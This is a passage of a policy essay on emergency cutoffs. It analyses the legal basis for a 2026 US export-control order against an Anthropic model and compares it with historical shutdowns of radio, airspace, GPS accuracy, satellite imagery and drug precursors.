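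The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs or name any controlled item they might help someone build. To block every reply because a few might be dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

**Access.** This leaves the ability to use the model, on which BIS's past statements favour Anthropic. In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It also told companies that the EAR "do not control services as such", with exceptions for certain work on missiles and on chemical or biological weapons, and for servicing items involved in an export violation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. A Fable 5 customer sees no more of the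 underlying system than a cloud customer does.

A December 2024 amendment may give the government a way around this. BIS now treats software licence keys like the software they unlock, so if the software later needs an export licence, new keys need one too. A Fable 5 login works somewhat like such a key, but the amendment covers keys to exported software, and Fable 5 customers receive no software from Anthropic except the app.

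The 2021 military-intelligence rule might have served the government better, because it covers exports and also "specific activities of U.S. persons" connected with military intelligence. BIS could plausibly have used it to stop Anthropic from serving the GRU even if nothing was exported. It would have been a much weaker basis for cutting off Canadians, and Lutnick does not appear to have relied on it.

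### The argument from mass querying

The government's best argument is that enough access to a model amounts to a release. In distillation, someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, which can pass on many of the other model's abilities. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this danger, since the Harvard Law Review essay notes that it has often warned about Chinese labs such as DeepSeek extracting abilities from its models this way. According to Hoefer, the reported suspicion about a China-linked group included a fear that it might use distillation, though that account rested on one source.

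The essay's reply is an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers run and people can barely read. Although a skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, the deemed export rule explicitly excludes object code. If object code isn't treated as a release even though source code can be laboriously extracted from it, it is hard to see why a model should be treated as one because information can be extracted by laborious questioning. The analogy works only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad does count as an export. But a foreign customer who is sent object code receives a copy of the program, whereas Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model.

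BIS's explanation of its 2016 definitions suggests another reply. BIS holds a person who hacks into a database, or uses a password to take technology from it without authorisation, responsible for the release. It treats the database's owner as an unwitting victim, who is liable only if they conspired with the intruder or knew what would happen. A lab that distils Fable 5 in breach of Anthropic's terms looks a lot like the intruder. On this analogy, BIS could act against the lab, or against a provider that knowingly kept serving it.

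Distillation also depends on a large volume of queries, so stricter identity checks for the heaviest accounts would address it without cutting off ordinary users. A determined lab could evade these checks by spreading its queries over thousands of small accounts, and an official who thought the model's abilities uniquely dangerous might not accept that risk. That would be a reason for Congress to write a rule on remote access, but it does little to show that the EAR already contained one.

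### How Congress and BIS have dealt with remote access

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers from the bill that export law had not traditionally covered online services. The inference is fair, but a court might give it little weight, since a bill passed by one chamber shows only what some later legislators believed about an older law.

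BIS's own behaviour is better evidence. In November 2026 it issued a rule to close a gap that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring protections for remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips, but it did not declare remote use to be an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new section 744.24 requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers the chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of what chips can do, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

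The control thus applies to a physical object that somebody ships or hands over. A Chinese company that rents chips can run its own software on them for months, which is much deeper remote use than typing questions to someone else's model. If BIS needed a new rule for rented chips, and even then had to regulate the hardware, the old rules are unlikely to have already covered questions typed to a model.

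BIS may not concede this. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reports that the bureau also made significant but "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access. The same rule formally removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, which BIS had left unenforced since May 2025. The government therefore has less written law about AI models than it had before the most prominent export control case involving one.

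The two measures also differed in pace. Anthropic had one evening to comply, while data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the public has 60 days to comment.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, did sue the government. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its software team included Canadians working in Canada. It filed the suit in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and arguing that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension, The Next Web reported. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

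According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, and that the company's contract gave it a right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that answering a prompt is not a release, and that Fable 5 and its replies are informational materials, which IEEPA protects.

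Then the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of its lawyers, as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court will answer that until someone challenges another such order. A cutoff of 18 days is shorter than most lawsuits, so a government that lifts its orders quickly may never have to defend them.

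During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer noted. With that data, Anthropic could perhaps respond to the next such order by cutting off only foreigners. The cutoff would then match the order's wording more closely, and fewer Americans like Legion's founders would have a reason to sue.

### Other emergency powers

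Just Security warned that without broader AI legislation, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives. The warning holds up fairly well, because each of the other powers available to a president is slower than the June letter, requires a graver emergency, or is poorly suited to a hosted American model.

| Authority | Trigger | Speed | Fit with a hosted American model |
|---|---|---|---|
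| "Is informed" letter, section 744.22 | Risk of diversion to military intelligence in listed countries | On receipt | Good for weights, doubtful for ordinary use |
| Interim controls, 50 U.S.C. § 4817 | Interagency process has identified the technology | On receipt, once that process is over | Same doubt about use; exempts informational materials |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Same day | Covers services; exempts informational materials |
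| Supply-chain rules | Technology from a company tied to a foreign adversary | Months | Poor; suits a Chinese-run chatbot better |
| Defense Production Act | National defence needs a product or service | Days to weeks | Poor; it directs supply |
| Section 706, Communications Act | War or threat of war, for wire networks | Same day | Untested; closes networks |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes entirely or largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. IEEPA reaches online services more easily than export law does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. However, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the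 "is informed" letter.

The Berman Amendment stops a president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. In 2020 the first Trump administration used IEEPA to order a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban that autumn, largely because the videos were informational materials. An AI model's replies are less clearly covered than videos that users make and share, because the company's own system generates the replies on request. The amendment may still cover them, since a reply is text or code that conveys information.

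The Harvard Law Review essay describes the Berman Amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. That is generally true, but the U.S. Code bars the Commerce Secretary from using section 4817's emerging-technology controls on anything that IEEPA's exceptions protect. The provision Lutnick cited therefore had the same limit, and if Legion's argument about informational materials was right, it weakened both the basis he chose and the alternative.

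The supply-chain rules rest on IEEPA too. Trump declared an emergency in 2019 over foreign adversaries' use of information technology, and Commerce then wrote rules that let it ban technology supplied to Americans by companies tied to those adversaries. The department issued its first full ban in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, after sending the company its provisional findings and considering the reply. Kaspersky had to stop new US sales on 20 July and stop updating its software on 29 September, 101 days after the announcement. Existing customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon stops recognising new threats if it isn't updated.

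The Kaspersky ban worked through the company's update servers, and the delay before it took full effect gave customers time to switch. In September 2024 many of them found that Kaspersky's software had replaced itself with UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. The federal government could use the same rules against a chatbot that a Chinese company runs for American users. The rules are a poor fit for Anthropic, an American company, because they are meant to keep foreign technology out.

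The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could use it to claim much of an AI company's computing capacity, and ordinary customers might lose access as a result. But the Act is meant to secure supplies, and it gives no power to ban a product for being dangerous. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find it both scarce and essential to national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act in an executive order that required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

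Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president may close any facility for wire communication. For radio stations, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. The wire power arguably covers internet networks, and perhaps the data centres on them, because the Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services that go with a transmission. No court has decided the question. Closing a network would also cut off everything else that runs over it, including hospital records and the tools that engineers were using to fix the danger.

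## Cutting off services: radio, airspace, satellite navigation and satellite images

The US government shut down private radio twice, in April 1917 and December 1941, under wartime powers much like section 706. It also cleared civilian aircraft from the country's airspace on 11 September 2001, reduced the accuracy of its navigation satellites' civilian signal for most of the 1990s, and several times kept commercial satellite images off the market. In each case the government either ran the service or licensed its operators, so officials knew whom to contact. These cutoffs worked best when there were few operators and anyone could see or hear a violation. The public trusted them more when it knew the conditions for restoring service.

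### The radio closures of 1917 and 1941

On 6 April 1917, the day Congress declared war on Germany, President Woodrow Wilson issued a radio order under the Radio Act of 1912, according to the U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917). The navy was to take over the stations it needed and could close all the others, with immediate effect. Thousands of hobbyists, known as amateurs, had built their own stations and talked to each other in Morse code. The navy closed all of these and banned listening as well as sending.

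*Amateur Radio Shut Down, 1917* (2017) reproduces one of the navy's letters, which told amateurs to disconnect their equipment from the antenna and the ground and to confirm this on an enclosed form. Anyone who did not return the form promptly could expect "a rigid investigation".

Sealing the stations took time. In Buffalo, New York, sheriff's deputies and police had closed more than 300 by mid-April, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of amateur radio during the war. In Baltimore, the local radio club helped to seal more than 235, some of them while the owners were out. The club also reported that nobody had yet closed any stations in Washington and that some in Philadelphia were still operating. The amateur radio magazine QST printed the club's report in July, three months after the order.

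The navy could at least hear anyone who kept transmitting. *Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) describes how operators at listening stations reported unfamiliar signals to three direction-finding posts. Each post took a bearing, and the point where the three lines crossed gave the transmitter's position to within about a mile. Investigators then drove there and searched the neighbourhood for antennas, which some amateurs had disguised as clothes lines or chicken netting. The navy confiscated the equipment and publicised the cases. According to Boucheron, this closed every station outside military control within a fairly short time.

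He could only have known about transmitters that somebody heard. German submarines off the Atlantic coast escaped notice for a while by using wavelengths of 60 to 75 metres, when commercial ships used nothing much below 500 metres. But amateurs who wanted to reach each other had to use wavelengths that the navy also monitored.

Receivers were much harder to find because they gave investigators no signal to trace, and nobody knows how many people went on listening. Two young electrical engineers in the Bronx ran fine enamelled wire around two apartment houses, hidden under the cornices, and kept a log of stations in France, Germany and Italy. An electrician repairing the building's bells happened to touch the wire and reported them. The engineers avoided internment because they could prove they were loyal citizens.

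The ban also caused trouble for amateurs who obeyed it. Some asked whether they could test transmitters on a "phantom antenna", which sends out almost no signal, and a naval officer replied that they could do "no radiotelegraphic experiments at all". QST then withheld an article on the subject. In Philadelphia, police and Secret Service officers investigated an amateur after someone in the neighbourhood reported suspicious noises. They found a hand key and a buzzer for practising Morse code, and the rest of his equipment packed in boxes.

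The fighting stopped on 11 November 1918, but the navy did not allow amateurs to listen again until 15 April 1919. Its notice, which the magazine publisher Gernsback printed in *Amateur Radio Restored* (1919), said that transmitting would resume once the president proclaimed peace, and that owners would need new licences because the old ones had all expired. In the meantime the navy had tried to make radio a permanent government monopoly, as Howeth recounts in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). Gernsback, who campaigned against the plan, said that it would have taken the airwaves away from more than 300,000 young men. That number may be too high, since he sold magazines to amateurs, but they had good reason to think that a wartime measure was becoming permanent.

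Amateurs could legally transmit again from 1 October 1919, according to United States Early Radio History, a website of period documents. *The Wayback Machine*, another history of amateur radio, gives the date as November, after a resolution in Congress had demanded an end to the ban. The United States remained formally at war with Germany until 1921, so the ban ended before the navy's stated condition was met, and pressure from Congress probably mattered more.

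The second closure was faster and better planned. By 1941 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed every amateur individually. It suspended them eight hours after the first bomb fell on Pearl Harbor, according to QST's *War Comes* (1942), and issued a formal order the next day. The amateurs' own headquarters station helped to spread the news. Its bulletin of 10 December, preserved in *Messages copied from W1AW about WWII*, explained that a governor, mayor or police chief could apply in writing to exempt an amateur whose station the defence effort needed. Within five days of the attack some stations were returning to the air. President Franklin Roosevelt then gave the Defense Communications Board, which he had created in 1940, his powers to control or close stations under section 606 (now 706) of the Communications Act (Federal Register, 1941).

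The government did not repeat the general ban on listening. Most American homes had a radio by then, and a ban would have been absurd and unenforceable, although officials made citizens of enemy countries hand in their short-wave receivers. The FCC began reopening amateur frequencies in August 1945, the month Japan surrendered. Amateurs had been off the air for longer than in the First World War, but this time nobody in government was trying to keep control of the airwaves, and amateurs returned far sooner after the fighting ended.

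### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

The FAA used existing powers to clear American airspace on 11 September 2001. Federal law gives it authority over the use of airspace, and pilots under air traffic control must ordinarily obey controllers' instructions. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, stopped all take-offs at about 9:25 am. At about 9:42 the centre learned that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

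The official 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. US airspace was clear of civilian traffic by 12:16 pm, roughly two and a half hours after the order. Canada took in more than 200 US-bound flights, many of them already over the ocean.

Airspace seems especially well suited to a cutoff. Controllers at a few dozen centres were already in contact with most of the pilots, and radar showed which aircraft had not complied. All of the aircraft would have had to land within hours anyway, so the FAA's job was mainly to bring them down safely and keep them on the ground.

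Military, police and some medical flights continued. Even these narrow exemptions caused suspicion, and a rumour spread that the government had let prominent Saudis fly out while everyone else was grounded. The Commission found no evidence that any flights of Saudi nationals took place before the airspace reopened.

The FAA reopened the airspace in stages. Airlines could fly again from 11 am on 13 September, using airports that had met new security rules. Private pilots flying on instruments could return the next day. Those flying by sight had to wait several more days and then stay away from about 30 large cities. Reagan National Airport, across the river from Washington, reopened to airlines on 4 October but not to private aircraft until 2005. Special rules for flying near the capital became permanent.

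Congress paid for part of the damage, which was unusual. On 22 September President George W. Bush signed a law that offered airlines up to $5 billion in compensation, partly for losses from the grounding, and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law covered air carriers but not crop-dusting businesses, which the government had treated more strictly.

A crop duster is a small aircraft that sprays pesticide at low altitude, and officials feared that terrorists could use one to spread a chemical or biological agent. Mohamed Atta, who flew the first hijacked aircraft into the World Trade Center, had asked about crop dusters in Florida. Attorney General John Ashcroft told a House committee on 24 September that a search of another suspect's computer had turned up a good deal of information about aerial spraying. The FAA had let crop dusters resume work soon after the attacks, but it grounded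 them again nationwide on Sunday 23 September and lifted the ban just after midnight on Tuesday. The limits around big cities kept them out of urban areas for weeks longer.

The danger of a germ attack by crop duster was real, but smaller than it seemed. Crop dusters release droplets of a hundred micrometres or more, because finer spray drifts off the field, whereas germs such as anthrax must arrive in particles of only a few micrometres to get deep into the lungs. An attacker would have had to refit the aircraft as well as steal it. But nobody in late September 2001 knew what the hijackers' associates had managed to do, and a ban of under two days was a small burden for protection against a possible attack.

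The FAA's grounding of crop dusters caused some losses for cotton growers in the South, who have their fields sprayed in September to strip the leaves before harvest. FBI agents also visited crop-duster operators across the country to ask about suspicious customers and to get the operators to secure their aircraft. The visits probably did more good than the grounding, since a thief would not have obeyed an FAA notice.

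### The blurred GPS signal

The Defense Department owns and runs GPS, the American satellite navigation system, so it could limit the civilian service without ordering anyone to act. From 1990, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate under a policy called Selective Availability. This was a standing restriction and not strictly a cutoff, but the department could loosen or tighten it from the ground at any time.

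A GPS satellite broadcasts the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and works out its position from at least four such distances. Selective Availability added small, constantly changing errors to the satellites' clocks, which only military receivers with the right keys could remove. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a clock error of 80 nanoseconds makes one distance wrong by about 24 metres, and errors from several satellites combine in the calculated position. The official civilian standard was only that a receiver would be within 100 metres of its true horizontal position 95 per cent of the time. Without the added errors, the same receivers were accurate to about 20 metres or better.

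Engineers soon got round the blurring with differential correction. A station's receiver sits at an exactly known position, so its true distance *r* from each satellite can be calculated. If the receiver measures *r* + *e*, the station broadcasts the error *e* by radio, and a nearby ship, whose own measurement has almost the same error, subtracts it. The method also removes most of the error caused by the atmosphere, so corrected positions were usually accurate to a few metres, which was better than the unblurred civilian signal. By the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting free corrections along the coasts to counter errors that another federal agency had deliberately added.

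The policy still had a reasonable defence. Corrections lose accuracy with distance from the station and go out of date within seconds, so an enemy would struggle to use them to guide a missile deep into foreign territory. But any competent army could set up correction stations for its own use. The blurring mostly affected people with no station nearby, such as hikers and drivers.

Selective Availability was meant to deny accuracy to enemies in wartime, but in its first major war it also affected American soldiers. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US military did not have enough military receivers for a campaign in a desert with few landmarks. It bought thousands of commercial ones, and some families mailed them to relatives at the front. All of these received the blurred civilian signal, so the Defense Department turned Selective Availability off during the build-up and did not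 restore it until after the war, in 1991.

A National Research Council panel recommended in 1995 that the department switch the blurring off immediately. President Bill Clinton promised the following year to end it within a decade, and he did so at midnight on 1 May 2000. Civilian receivers worldwide became several times more accurate within minutes, without any change to their equipment. Clinton justified the decision partly by pointing out that the military could now deny GPS signals in one region without affecting everyone else. In 2007 the department announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

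By then Europe was building its own system, Galileo. The European Commission had proposed it in 1999, when the blurring was still in place, and argued that Europe should not rely on a signal that a foreign military controlled. The objection still applied after Selective Availability ended, because a US president could turn the blurring back on or deny the signal to a region. In December 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe risked becoming a technological vassal without Galileo. European transport ministers approved the money in March 2002, almost two years after the blurring ended.

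American objections probably strengthened the European case for Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to complain that Galileo might use frequencies close to those of a planned US military signal, which would stop American forces from jamming one without harming the other. A 2004 agreement moved the signals apart. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, after billions of euros of spending. Doubts about American control were only part of the reason for building it, since Europe also wanted the jobs and the industry. The United States had never switched GPS off for its allies, but its ability to do so helped justify a second system. Now that Galileo exists, cutting off GPS would accomplish less.

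### Shutter control and the 2001 purchase

Commercial satellite companies photograph places that journalists and aid workers often cannot visit, and the same images can help an army choose targets. Since 1992, every US operator has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A licence provision known as shutter control lets the government order a company to withhold images on national security grounds. Because the order goes to the satellite operator and not to a newspaper, it is largely safe from a First Amendment challenge, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

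No administration has ever formally used the power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity over the country on Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph it at high resolution. The satellite's operator reportedly received about $2 million a month. The purchase required no finding of danger and gave the company no reason to sue. It worked because no other company could sell such images.

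That condition soon disappeared as other countries launched their own satellites. In 2020 the government narrowed its rules, acknowledging that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data. It also promised to apply restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

The government can also cut off access to satellite images simply as the customer that bought them. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified images it had bought from commercial companies, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to the country. The suspension was part of a dispute over peace talks and ended within days, once Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems.

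### The 2026 restrictions on images of the Middle East

The longest American restriction on commercial satellite images began during the 2026 war with Iran and was officially voluntary. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. On 6 March it put a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. It said the delay was meant to protect people on the ground and did not say whether the government had asked for it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken since about 9 March, because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so, according to Shakil (2026) for Reuters.

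Planet kept an exemption for urgent needs and for releases "in the public interest", and decided each case itself. Vantor also restricted its images, but said it was following its own long-standing policies and had received no explicit request.

The request to the companies did not have to respect the 2020 promise to limit restrictions to the smallest area and the shortest period, as a formal shutter control order apparently would have. As with OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, there was no order for anyone to challenge in court. The companies had strong reasons to agree. The government is their main customer, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), a Russian-language report from Israel, and defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business.

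The government wanted to stop Iran from using the images to aim at American forces. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any US company, and several news organisations reported that Iran got its images from China. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying them. Iran also had a satellite it had acquired in 2024. The restriction may have deprived Iran of an extra source, but it can't have left Iranian forces without satellite images.

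Researchers and journalists lost more, and their substitutes were slower or less detailed. Some bought single images from Airbus, the European aerospace company, for a few hundred dollars each. Others used Copernicus, the European Union's free but lower-resolution satellite programme. The *Washington Post* used pictures that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the newspaper located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against European images. The newspaper counted at least 228 damaged structures or items of equipment across 15 American bases, far more than officials had acknowledged.

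An American newspaper was therefore using pictures from the enemy to check the Pentagon's account. Early in the war, commercial images had helped to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike that killed 175 people at a school, which the Pentagon initially disputed. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that outsiders most need such images in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even Planet's first delay, of four days, was longer than that.

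Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted that there was a military reason for some restriction. But he thought a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and he suspected that embarrassment explained the indefinite one. The government could reply that a radar station does not move in two weeks, and that an attacker can use older pictures to see which strikes to repeat. But every agency that CJR asked either declined to comment or did not reply, so suspicion was natural.

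The ban had no announced end either. By early July Planet had released some new images, which Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) used to describe damage to Iranian military sites. But Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), summarising a *New York Times* opinion video, reported that in November the company was still restricting images at the government's request. The limits covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed, so protecting troops is a weak explanation for the limits there.

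The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Stricter rules would not affect foreign suppliers. NEWSru.co.il reported that Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily provide pictures of the same areas.

Gulf governments are also looking for other sources of satellite images. The United Arab Emirates has had five radar satellites in full operation since June, and Washington cannot switch them off. But the country built them with Iceye, a Finnish company, and Kelevitch notes that by mid-July European export controls had already delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. In August, Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan. Both have imaging satellites, and Pakistan launched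 all of its own from China.

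## Cutting off goods: chemicals and equipment

No agency controls fertiliser as directly as the Defense Department controlled the GPS signal. When officials try to cut off supply, barns already hold stocks, many merchants are still selling, and buyers may turn to smugglers or to another chemical that does the same job.

A cutoff of goods therefore tends to cause a shortage that lasts until suppliers adapt. The cutoff's value depends on how severe the shortage is and how long it lasts. The best measurements of both come from illegal drugs, because police test the drugs they seize and hospitals record why patients come in.

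### The 1995 seizures of methamphetamine ingredients

Illegal laboratories can make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and allergy medicines. Chemicals like these, which become part of the finished drug, are called precursors. Between May and December 1995, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized more than 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three "rogue" chemical companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Voluntary help from legitimate chemical companies kept another 15.5 tonnes from reaching such firms.

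*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared Californian records from before and after the action, using the same records for other drugs as a check. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and use among people arrested by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general change in how hospitals recorded drug cases can't explain the drop in methamphetamine admissions.

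The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their old levels within 18 months. Judged by price alone, the operation would have seemed to have stopped working by the autumn, when hospitals were probably still seeing fewer patients.

Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of substantial reductions in property or violent crime. Perhaps the drug caused less crime than people assumed, or perhaps users who kept buying it stole more to pay the higher price. *Dual-Edged Benefits of Drug Policing*, a study of Australia's sudden heroin shortage of 2001, lends some support to the second idea. It attributes to the shortage an 8.4 per cent rise in crime in the first month, followed by a long decline that left crime roughly 23 per cent lower by 2019. The early rise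 is easier to believe than the later figure, because much else changed in Australia over those 18 years.

It's also unclear how much of the shortage the DEA's seizures caused, because a federal law that tightened controls on the same chemicals took effect in 1995 too. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 studies of such measures, including work by another team on the law. That team found that hospital admissions in California fell by 48 per cent and purity fell by about 68 percentage points across the continental United States. These figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that both teams almost certainly measured the same collapse and attributed it to different causes, yet the review counts the law and the seizures as two separate successes. A cautious reading is that the seizures and the tighter rules together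 produced a shortage of at most 18 months, and that nobody knows what the seizures would have done alone.

### What later studies add

Giommoni and colleagues assessed 37 measures and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Both measures that shut down rogue suppliers worked, as did five of the ten rules aimed at wholesalers, but only seven of the 25 aimed at shops did.

The other shutdown was in Mexico in 2007, when the authorities closed a pharmaceutical company that was supplying drug makers. Treatment admissions fell by 56 per cent in Mexico, and voluntary admissions fell by 48 per cent in Texas. Both effects lasted into 2008. Surveys found that the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45 per cent and stayed below its old level until at least 2014. This is hard to reconcile with US seizures of the drug, which had partly recovered within a year. Mexico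 also banned the main precursor outright in 2008, so the closure may not be the only cause.

From 2004, American states restricted shop sales of cold medicines, and a federal law followed. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) used differences in when states acted to separate the effect of the rules from national trends. The rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent but did not change consumption, arrests or prices.

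Imports explain most of this. Freylejer and Orr, in a 2023 study described by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that the controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Mexican producers then took a bigger share of the market, which offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise Americans would otherwise have seen. Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories there but no effect on the price.

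Even the fall in laboratories was partly temporary. GAO (2013), Congress's auditor, found that police discoveries of laboratories and dump sites declined through 2007 and then rose again, after drug makers changed how they made the drug and how they obtained the medicine. The restrictions were still useful because fewer home laboratories meant fewer fires and less poisonous waste, but they didn't reduce drug use.

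The rules also applied to people buying medicine for a cold. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* lists the federal requirements: customers must show identification, ask at the counter and buy no more than 9 grams a month. The burden is mostly time and inconvenience, so the study used a choice experiment to put a value on it.

Dobkin and Nicosia thought the 1995 success came from an unusually concentrated supply of ingredients, and they doubted that officials could repeat it with heroin or cocaine. But according to later work by Giommoni and colleagues, measures against methamphetamine mostly wore off within four months to two years, while a 1989 law disrupted heroin for two to five years and a 2006 rule on one chemical used to make cocaine had effects for at least seven. They think this is because methamphetamine producers can relocate and change ingredients more easily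 than heroin and cocaine producers can. A cutoff's success may therefore depend less on the number of suppliers than on whether users can find substitutes.

The cocaine findings come from a handful of studies, mostly by one research group, and a 2015 commentary called them "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test that nobody has run. If the findings are right, every country that imports South American cocaine should have had the same disruption in 2006.

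The review includes no measures more recent than 2010 and no studies that cover fentanyl. Chemists now design new precursors to stay off official lists, which also limits what emergency powers to ban a new drug can achieve. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that worldwide seizures of methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85 per cent. This is partly because producers moved to countries with weaker controls.

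### How much harm a temporary shortage averts

A made-up example shows how to value a shortage that fades. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose a market normally sells 100 units of a product a month, and every five units lead to one hospital admission, or 20 admissions a month. A cutoff halves supply, and suppliers then close a fifth of the remaining gap each month. The shortfall is 50 units in the first month, 40 in the second and 32 in the third.

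If *D* is the first month's shortfall and *r* is the share of the gap that closes each month, the total shortfall is

*D* + *D*(1 − *r*) + *D*(1 − *r*)² + … = *D* / *r*

Here that is 50 / 0.2 = 250 units, or 50 admissions.

| Month | Shortfall (units) | Admissions averted that month | Admissions averted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 32 | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 16.4 | 3.3 | 36.9 |
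| 12 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 46.6 |

In its first year, a cutoff described as having "halved supply" prevents about 47 of 240 admissions, or just under a fifth.

The formula also shows that the speed of recovery matters as much as the size of the initial effect. If suppliers close 40 per cent of the gap each month, the cutoff averts only 25 admissions in total. The benefit would be smaller still if users could replace the product within days, as they might when switching from one AI model to a close rival.

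Lawful users' losses do not fade in the same way. Suppose they lose the equivalent of four admissions each month. The cutoff is then worth keeping for five months, because it averts 4.1 admissions in the fifth month but only 3.3 in the sixth. Ending it after five months leaves a net gain equivalent to about 14 admissions. Keeping it for the whole year leaves a small net loss, because lawful users lose the equivalent of 48 admissions while the cutoff averts only 46.6. If lawful users find substitutes too, their losses shrink and the order can reasonably last longer.

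Real markets don't recover this smoothly. Suppliers may need months to find a new source, and each month the gap stays at its widest prevents another 10 admissions. The example also assumes that harm rises and falls in step with supply. That was roughly true of hospital admissions in California but not of crime, and it is badly wrong when the dangerous users need very little of the product.

### Fertiliser bans

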